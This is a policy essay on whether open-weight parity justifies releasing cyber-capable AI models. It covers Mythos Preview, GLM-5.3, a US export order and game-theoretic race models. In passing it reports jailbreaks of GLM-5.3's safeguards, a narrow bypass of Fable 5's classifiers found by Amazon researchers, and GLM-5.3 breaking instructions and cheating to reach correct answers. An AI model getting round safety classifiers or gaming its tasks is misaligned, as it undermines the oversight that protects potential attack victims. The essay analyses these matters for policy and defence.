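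GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI set it to work on ten exploit-building tasks. SaferAI, a non-profit, got the same result on its cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Whoever runs the weights can in any case remove the refusals. Someone trying to misuse a model may therefore get more out of an open one than a closed one with higher scores, so the danger can spread before the scores are equal.

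The comparison may leave out the strongest models. CAISI's May estimate for V4 Pro covered only publicly released models. Its July report included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners and which scored 57% on the exploit-building benchmark, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. If leading developers hold back their best models, the gap between public models will narrow even though no dangerous ability has spread. Releasing one of those models could then add far more risk than the published lag suggests.

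### Did other models match Mythos Preview?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and to build exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 was just as good, or that small open models could find the same flaws. If they were right, Anthropic had little reason to restrict the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion for each skill.

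The sceptics were wrong about exploit building. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend (90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months) and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Some of the confusion arose because evaluators first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the much stronger version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several of the older benchmarks were also so nearly solved that they could not separate the two models.

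The sceptics have a better case on finding software flaws. AISLE, a start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, ran Mythos Preview on their code, and it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than earlier AI tools. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, found in June that GLM-5.2 was on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws.

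AISLE's result shows less than it appears to, because recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is easier than searching a large program for one, and a model that flags code too readily will recognise almost any flaw. In an invented example, a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model that flags all ten, plus 5% of the sound functions, produces about 510 reports, of which 2% are real. If it flags only 0.1% of the sound functions, it produces about 20 reports, and half are real. Both models find every flaw, but only the second produces a list short enough for a small team to check. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. AISLE's comparison also did not cover exploit-building.

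Open models closed most of the remaining gap over the summer. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 scored 54% on the exploit-building benchmark in Z.ai's own tests, more than double its predecessor's 24% and close to what CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws, 84.5% to 83.8%, but on a benchmark that Epoch AI already regarded as essentially solved in June. After Anthropic ran its own tests in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Abdullahi (2026) reported the result in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. In October, Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete some long, multistage attacks, which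 had previously been out of reach, though the model also broke instructions, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

The claim that open models matched Mythos Preview was false for exploits in April and July, but nearly true by September. By then Anthropic had Mythos 5, which scored 78%.

### Did harm follow?

Z.ai itself treated GLM-5.3 as dangerous. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Fasano and colleagues still got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts, using simple techniques that all failed on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but AISI and CAISI had found the safeguards on earlier Chinese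 models equally weak.

Developers of open-source software often publish the code of a security fix some time before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test at Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes in the Firefox browser and produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

Evidence of actual harm is much harder to interpret. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and that little had changed although its weights had been public for over a month. Many critical flaws in widely used software then came to light, including PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a platform where programmers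 store code, and people began to speak of "Black October".

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisited his claim on 30 October. He largely stands by it but is "nervous about it". He now doubts that "fine" describes an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, and he gives more credit to those in AI safety who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He still thinks some warnings were overblown. An attack needs several things to go right, and even the Firefox exploit works only if someone lures a victim to a prepared website.

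There are good reasons to doubt that open models caused the October wave. A disclosure means only that someone reported a flaw, often a defender who wanted it fixed, not that anyone used it. Disclosures had also begun to climb long before GLM-5.3. Across 21 large organisations, Epoch AI counted 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline and 262% more in May, when selected defenders had access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits for it. Lambert attributes the wave to AI models in general and thinks the most likely explanation is that more people are searching and patching. The theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the same month is also weak evidence that software flaws are leading to new harm because, as Lambert points out, the crypto industry has a long history of hacks.

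The autumn's record is too short and too mixed to show whether the spread of Mythos-level skills through open models was harmless or caused the damage. Criminals do not disclose which model they used, and harm may come months after a model spreads, as attackers learn what it can do.

### What the lag means for an expansion decision

A developer that claims open-weight models already match its new model in a dangerous skill is usually wrong when the model is ready. Half a year later, the claim may well be true. In that case, releasing the model early mostly makes harm happen sooner. Lambert holds roughly this view. He expected a leak of Mythos Preview to look more like an acceleration than "a step change in risk".

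Bringing harm forward still adds to the total, and a developer can use the lag to estimate how much. In another invented example, general access to a new model leads to two extra serious attacks a month until an open-weight model of equal ability arrives. Release today would add 12 attacks if the lag were six months, about six with the shortest lag in the table, and 16 with the longest. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can work with the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. By Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview helped its selected users find more than 10,000 flaws in this way.

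In September, Anthropic could have argued with some justification that GLM-5.3 made it pointless to keep restricting Mythos Preview. That argument did not apply to Mythos 5, which was well ahead of GLM-5.3 at building exploits. As long as open models trail by several months, parity with them can justify wider access to a developer's previous model but not to its newest.

Leading developers also partly control how far behind their rivals are. Graphistry's researchers suspected that Z.ai built GLM-5.2 by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, in this case those of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not comment, and the suspicion remains unproven. If it is correct, a developer that widens access to its best model also gives rivals better training material, and can sooner cite their progress to justify wider access.

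## What part did the argument play in the 2026 release of Mythos-class models?

When Anthropic released a Mythos-class model (its name for a tier above its Opus models) to the public in June 2026, it argued that its safeguards had improved, not that rivals had already caught up. Three days later, a US government order took the model offline. Anthropic then used the parity argument, saying that a gap in those safeguards had exposed nothing new.

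| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: about 50 vetted organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview: about 200, once the new ones met Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5: everyone, with cyber and biology requests blocked. Mythos 5: existing users of Mythos Preview |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: nobody |
| 26 June | Mythos 5: some US organisations |
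| 1 July | Fable 5: everyone again. Mythos 5: still only some US organisations |

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic first gave access to Mythos Preview through a programme described in its *Project Glasswing*. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They used the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

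Anthropic had two reasons for stopping there. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release. It also expected other developers to catch up, writing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. A developer making the parity argument starts from much the same forecast and concludes that it may as well release, whereas Anthropic concluded that defenders should use the time before that happened.

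In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, most of them providers of critical infrastructure. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports a new total of about 200. The White House had reportedly opposed an earlier plan to add 70, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, and Anthropic said it had worked with the government before adding the 150. Anthropic again did not cite rivals' models to justify the expansion. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* reports that Anthropic now saw the bottleneck as disclosing, verifying and patching flaws rather than finding them.

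The general release came a week later. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers that look for distillation attempts and requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic set these classifiers to block too much rather than too little, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 was released without the cyber safeguards.

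The evidence that the safeguards worked was good but incomplete. Outside researchers competing for a bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. However, the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. In Anthropic's own evaluations, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, but nobody was trying to bypass them.

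Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, gave the same reason in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, telling Nolan (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Nolan also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier. A company about to sell shares has an interest in selling its best model, but that isn't evidence that the safety explanation was a pretext.

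Anthropic's comments about rivals in the launch announcement weigh against a parity claim. It wrote that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. It blocked distillation because a competitor that trained on Fable 5's answers could release similar abilities without safeguards. It said Mythos-class models were dangerous because they could give attackers help unavailable from other sources, and its example of another source was a search engine. The argument from competition in Anthropic's Risk Report came in August, two months after the release.

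The release was designed to give the public no more help with cyberattacks than it already had. Someone who asked Fable 5 for help with an attack would get an answer from Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. If the classifiers worked perfectly, the release would add no cyber risk relative to Anthropic's previous model, whatever any rival did. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the resulting risks as "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". A developer reaches this kind of parity by adding safeguards, whereas the usual argument treats parity as a reason to do without them.

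### The export order

On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the two new models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

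The department had sent an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence, without the public consultation that a new rule would require. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare three days later that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. The department cited a provision on military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Neither provision settles whether using a model counts as an export.

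The order relied on the "deemed export" rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. That rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as sending it to that person's home country. Fable 5's users see its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The department could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. But the same rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the program's source code.

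A company filed suit on 23 June on similar grounds. The essay also mentions an exception for software already in wide circulation, which might have helped Anthropic. That exception depends on how widely the company's own product has spread. The essay does not raise equivalent products from other countries as a legal objection, though US export law considers them in other settings.

### The dispute over equivalent models

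Anthropic pointed to comparable models when it disputed whether the order made sense. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. In its first statement, Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found were minor and already known, and that the capability was "widely available from other models (including OpenAI's GPT-5.5)". It added that if a narrow bypass of this kind justified a recall, hardly any developer could release a new model.

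Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that more than 40 people had signed it by Sunday evening, including the chief executive of the security company Sophos. SC Media later counted over 100. The signatories wrote that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and Chinese models such as Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the behaviour that had caused alarm, and complained that the order took the best models away from defenders.

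Stamos made a more precise argument than the usual claim of parity. He told Axios that the government seemed to be worried about Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", which shows that a flaw is real. Security teams need these, but they can also serve as blueprints for attacks. He said only Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could turn one into a complete attack without human help. He compared open Chinese models with Fable 5 only at analysing flaws, where he said they were not far behind. This is consistent with evaluations that summer, which found open models close to the leaders at discovering flaws but far behind at exploiting them.

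The letter asked the government to lift its restrictions on both models, but its parity argument applied only to Fable 5, which, with a narrow bypass, did what other models did. By Stamos's own account, Mythos 5 did something no rival could, so the case for restoring it had to rest on who would use it and what they would fix.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports tests in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. It adds that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. All eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, which belongs to the smallest and cheapest class of Claude models.

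These results are strong evidence that the incident itself gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique. Even Haiku 4.5 can do the task, so it is too easy to show how the models differ, and the comparison cannot show what the same technique would have extracted from Fable 5 on a harder target. Anthropic responded that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. That is a claim about how its classifiers work, and no comparison with Kimi could establish it.

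### How the order ended

Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US companies on 26 June. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls altogether four days later, after a review of the national security concerns.

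In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

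Between 12 and 30 June, the safeguard and Anthropic's relationship with the government changed, but the availability of equivalent models did not. Officials may also have come to accept the evidence about other models, though a bitter earlier quarrel between the administration and Anthropic makes their motives hard to judge. But if they had accepted parity as sufficient reason for the release, Anthropic would not have needed the new classifier, which blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming in order to withhold help that people can get from Haiku 4.5.

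The episode also led Anthropic to propose a rule in which parity has a fixed place. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its version has four criteria:

1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
2. Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works for.
3. Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort an attack then takes.
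4. Discoverability: how easily someone can get hold of the technique.

The first criterion uses a post-AI baseline. This suits triage, because a team facing ten new jailbreaks should start with the ones that give attackers something they lack. But a jailbreak's score will fall as other models improve. One that gave access to Mythos Preview's exploit-building ability would have scored high in June and much lower by late September, when GLM-5.3's weights were public.

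### Whether delay helps defenders

The quarrel over one order reflected a wider disagreement about whether holding back cyber capabilities does any good. Tech Policy Press described it as a tension between managing risk by controlling access and relying on innovation, diffusion and competition.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restricting access harms defenders more than attackers. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software before anyone else sees it. He adds that skilled attackers have less to gain from AI because they can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means, and that open-weight models, which attackers can adapt for hacking, are only a few months behind. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi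 Networks, similarly told SC Media that defenders must assume their adversaries already have models almost as powerful.

Saxe's case for widening access to closed models depends less on parity than it first seems. He thinks attackers will avoid services where dedicated teams can watch and block them, and he wants wide access combined with monitoring and rapid response. If he is right, widening access to a closed model would mostly help defenders, even if the model is better than any open one. The evidence is mixed. Just Security recounts that Anthropic had earlier exposed a campaign in which hackers working for the Chinese state used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. The attackers used a monitored service, but they were caught and succeeded against only a handful of targets.

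The argument about monitoring cannot apply to open weights, so Saxe makes a different argument for them. American developers have been leaving the open-weight market to Chinese competitors, and he fears that models under Beijing's indirect control could end up running commands on most of the West's servers. He accepts that stronger American open models would help some attackers, but he thinks the supply-chain danger from Chinese models dramatically outweighs that.

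Just Security argues for delay but concedes much of what Saxe says. It accepts that restriction "only buys time", because OpenAI and Google will probably develop similar abilities and Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months. But it argues that defenders can use that time, since a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who repair them. Saxe has in mind expert teams that can already break into any system, while Just Security is worried about governments and criminal groups that have never been able to mount such attacks and might now start.

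Both sides agree that the lag is a matter of months, but they disagree about what defenders can do in that time. Mythos Preview provides some evidence. Its head start lasted about five months, from its announcement in April to Anthropic's finding in September that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. Early access produced some impressive results. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shipped 271 additional fixes in its April release, more than 20 times its monthly average.

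Mozilla has an engineering team and can send updates directly to its users. Many schools, hospitals and utilities lack the money for repairs, and their older systems have no patches to install. The value of a delay therefore depends more on how fast flaws are repaired than on how fast they are found. In a hypothetical example, vetted defenders find 1,000 serious flaws a month and software owners can repair 400. After five months, defenders have found 5,000 flaws and owners have repaired 2,000, leaving 3,000 open when attackers get a similar model. Finding flaws twice as fast would not increase the number repaired, but repairing them twice as fast would raise it to 4,000. At the original rate, a sixth month of delay would allow 400 more repairs.

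One reason to favour the June expansion is that an operator of a power grid or a hospital network can apply repairs that a software company can only publish. The expansion also added risk, because each additional organisation is another possible route to unauthorised access. At least one group had gained such access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors before the expansion.

The restriction also caused political problems. Most of the first users were American. Just Security reports that European allies felt sidelined and asked why a foreign private company was making decisions that affected their national security. If only a few large companies have the best defensive tools, smaller organisations may have to move their systems to those companies for protection.

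### OpenAI's parallel decisions

OpenAI also used tiers of access. Just Security says its Trusted Access for Cyber programme had the same aim as Project Glasswing, which was to give defenders a head start before malicious hackers have equivalent tools. By early June, OpenAI had also launched a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for testing (Liyanage, 2026, *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to 16 Countries*). On 26 June, the day some American companies got Mythos 5 back, OpenAI gave another new model a limited release, according to Albergotti and Smith.

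That spring, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 on general sale while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from the general public. GPT-5.5 was the weaker of the two at building exploits, so the companies may have been applying similar standards to models of different strength. But once GPT-5.5 was public, it became part of the baseline for judging Anthropic's models, and both Anthropic and Stamos's group could cite it as proof that a bypass of Fable 5 revealed nothing special.

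The order named only Anthropic's two models. If the government was worried about the behaviour in Amazon's report, then on Anthropic's evidence it had the same reason to restrict GPT-5.5, and could not have done anything about Kimi K2.7. This is the strongest use of equivalence in the case. It supports treating similar products alike, which a regulator could do as easily by restricting both American companies' models as by restricting neither's.

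### Parity beside safeguards and benefits to defenders

If Anthropic had made parity with open-weight models its test for general release, it would have waited until September instead of releasing Fable 5 in June. Safeguards allowed the earlier date because they let Anthropic release most of a model's usefulness while withholding the capabilities that were ahead of everyone else's. Parity would eventually have allowed Anthropic to release the dangerous skills too, but a developer with good classifiers has no reason to hurry to release them on those grounds.

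Safeguards were also easier to check than the claim about other models. AISI and CAISI could test Fable 5's classifiers for weak points because Anthropic gave them access. To verify the claim about other models, the government would have had to run the same tasks on models from three or more developers and decide which tasks were hard enough to be informative. Anthropic took over two weeks to publish its list of matching models, and it had already built the fix by then.

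The parity argument was strongest on the narrow question of how serious one incident was. Anthropic had the specific outputs, could run the same requests on other models within days, and found no difference. That is much easier than showing that two models are equally dangerous in general. It also didn't require predicting which attackers would switch models, because anyone could already get the same answers from Opus 4.8 without a trick.

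The benefit to defenders determined who should get the model first, which neither of the other criteria can do. A finding of parity applies equally to a hospital, a bank and a criminal, so it gives no reason to choose between them. Anthropic's case for Mythos 5 depended on choosing recipients, because the model was more dangerous than its rivals and the organisations that received it had flaws to find and the means to repair at least some of them. In late June the government accepted a version of that reasoning when it restored Mythos 5 to selected American organisations before it restored public access to Fable 5.

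## What happens when every developer measures itself against its rivals?

Each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so parity claims can be true every time developers make them and still lead to a dangerous result. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could wear down safety standards. In a "race to the bottom", one careless developer prompts the others to drop their safeguards quickly. In what they call the "boiling frog" dynamic, many small increases in risk add up unnoticed.

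### When the least careful developer sets the standard

Suppose five developers protect their models well and a sixth releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Each of the five can then say that its own strict filters achieve little, and has a commercial reason to say so, since customers may prefer a less restrictive product. The developer that cares least about safety then sets the standard for all six. Williams and colleagues think this could happen unless a government steps in.

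A developer can also lower the standard without being careless. When Meta decides how to release a model below its critical threshold, it weighs the model's benefits as well as its risks, so it may reasonably accept modest safeguards on a very useful model. Other companies could then cite that model as a reason to loosen their own safeguards, even if their models do not have the same benefits.

In its framework, OpenAI tries to prevent such a race by promising to stay "more protective" than the rival it cites, but that promise rules out very little. If the rival blocks 50% of misuse attempts, a developer that used to block 99% can keep the promise by blocking 51%, which raises the share of attempts that get through from 1% to 49%. The promise does stop developers from undercutting each other indefinitely, since nobody who keeps it can fall below the worst developer. But if the worst developer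 drops to 20%, the rest could drop to 21% without breaking the promise.

Preventing a harmful adjustment therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's other conditions. Its duties to "rigorously confirm" the facts about the rival and to disclose the change make a mistaken or secret adjustment less likely, but only the requirement not to "meaningfully increase" overall risk limits the size of an adjustment. Whether that requirement would prevent the drop from 99% to 51% depends on what people do when a model refuses their request. The table is based on 1,000 hypothetical misusers who all try the stricter developer's model first.

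| What people do when the first model blocks them | Succeed when it blocks 99% | Succeed when it blocks 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | 10 | 490 |
| Try the rival, whose filter misses different requests | 505 | 745 |
| Try the rival, whose filter misses the same requests | 500 | 500 |

The second row assumes that the two filters fail independently, so each person gets two separate chances. The third row assumes that every request the stricter filter misses would also get past the rival's. The same change in safeguards can leave misuse unchanged, raise it by almost half or multiply it by 49. The two models could be equally capable in all three cases, so a developer that has only established parity cannot know which case applies.

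### When small increases add up

Now suppose that several developers release ten models one after another, and that each model raises total risk by 10% over the level its predecessor left. After n releases,

total risk = starting risk × 1.1^n

If each release raises risk by 10%, the tenth leaves it at 2.6 times the starting level. All ten releases pass if each developer compares its model with those already available and the limit is a 15% increase. A fixed pre-AI baseline with a limit of twice the starting risk would stop the eighth release, which would raise risk from 1.95 to 2.14 times the starting level. The eighth developer could still go ahead if better safeguards kept its increase over the level after seven releases below about 2.6%.

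The fixed limit disadvantages the eighth developer, whose model may be no worse than the seven that used up the allowance. But a moving baseline also has a practical weakness, because small steps are hard to measure. Suppose 20% of novices succeed at a dangerous task at the start, and each of ten releases multiplies that rate by 1.1. By the formula for trial size given earlier, researchers would need about 7,100 people in each group to detect the first step reliably, but only about 35 to detect the total effect of all ten. Developers that each test only the latest step will therefore usually find no significant difference.

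This is the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. Williams and colleagues add that a gradual rise in risk may cause less public backlash than a sudden one, and so remove one of the pressures that might have stopped it.

### What race models predict

Economists and philosophers have studied similar problems with mathematical models of races. These models mostly concern how fast or how carefully companies develop AI, and few cover who gets access to it, but they still show when one company's behaviour changes another's.

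*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

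If nobody knows how capable anyone is, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

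With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose from its own recklessness. More information can also increase the risk. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a case with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
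| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, a team that knows it is weak takes more risks because it cannot win otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so it becomes less safe as the second team gets closer. This is a problem for parity testing, because evidence that a rival has caught up makes the leader less careful. But if capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own strength, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

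Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the model, each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates but keeps all the commercial benefit of arriving early. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

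| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and adjusted the model so that three labs would race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. The result for a lab that slows down alone is more useful. If one of the three adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two slow only a little and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. A lab in this position could truthfully say that acting alone does much less than acting together, but not that it makes no difference.

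Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if they all published their findings immediately, because with complete parity nobody could get ahead by racing. But real releases are late and incomplete, and Gan's model does not include members of the public who misuse what the labs publish.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, and the firms' top speed is 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The rate of disaster if both firms race past what safety research can handle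 is roughly λ.

- If λ is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms can only race.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g) × α, they may both race or both keep pace with safety research.
- If λ is above (1 − g) × α, permanent racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace is.

In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so λ, at 0.9, falls between the limits of 0.5 and 1. Both firms would earn more if both held back, but a leader that slows down against a rival that will race regardless earns about 1.5% less than if it kept racing. In this middle range, the claim that "they will do it anyway" can become true because each firm believes it about the other.

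The firms can sustain restraint by agreeing that if either breaks the pattern, both will race from then on. This suggests a defence of competitor clauses, because a promise to loosen safeguards if a rival does might deter the rival. But the threat works only if the rival doesn't want it carried out. Both firms in the model lose everything in a disaster, whereas a company that ignores misuse may be glad to see a stricter competitor give up its reputation for safety.

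*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper, uses a different model and reaches the gloomier conclusion that competitors deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. A company has little reason to let another go first if it will suffer the same disaster either way. The disagreement depends partly on whether a company believes its own restraint would make its rivals more careful.

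*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how 338 people, playing in pairs, chose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a simple race. The unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising it from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to participants' choices, nor did their attitudes to risk.

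Their opponents' behaviour mattered more. In the fullest analyses, an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round nearly doubled the odds that a player would make one. Falling behind also seemed to matter, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the players were risking only their own rewards, so the experiment is modest evidence that people copy a competitor's carelessness.

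### When delays and promises help

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms deciding when to release competing AI systems. The systems become better and safer the longer the firms work on them, but the firm that releases first takes most of the market. When its share is 70%, both firms release at time 0.38 on the model's scale, although 2.64 would be best for society. Promises to wait don't change this if nobody can enforce them. If rivals can see a broken promise and punish it, both firms can wait until 2.40.

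Qi argues that a mandatory delay would backfire if regulators froze models while reviewing them. Firms would declare their models finished earlier and release them on the same day as before, with less work done. A delay of 0.19 would cut the quality of the released model from about 32% of the maximum to 17%. If firms could keep improving their models during the wait, the delay would help.

The result that a delay can backfire by making firms rush is less secure than it looks. A delay that applies equally to both firms reduces all their payoffs in the same proportion, so neither has a reason to finish early, and both would release the same models later. Rushing makes more sense if a competitor outside the rule, such as a foreign developer, could still release on the old date. Qi also assumes that a better model is safer. A better model may make fewer blunders, but it can also give an attacker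 more help.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines who should get a model first. An attacker has to find a software flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. If both get the same model at once, the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. Giving it to defenders first provides them with a head start, and this was also the best choice for the lab across the range of capabilities the researchers considered. They obtained the capability figures from a panel of language models, so the figures are rough.

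Their model has only one lab, so it leaves out the main threat to the defenders' head start. A rival that releases an equally capable model halfway through the early-access period ends it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a 2026 paper, accounts for this by valuing a delay according to how quickly attackers can find a substitute and how quickly the chosen defenders put the model to use. Qi also predicts that firms will shorten staged releases as the reward for being first grows. Competition therefore makes a delay less useful and gives labs more reason to shorten it.

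Cooperation is also harder when firms can see a rival's progress only once it deploys a model, a case Fudenberg and Koh consider. In the middle range of risk, restraint lasts only if the lag between building and deploying a model is short, since a long lag lets a cheating firm build a large lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that more information usually increased the danger. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model use information to judge how close the race is, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's use it to catch a rival that abandons restraint. Publishing what a company has built may therefore do more good when others can still respond than when they have already made their choices.

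### Erosion and restraint in 2025 and 2026

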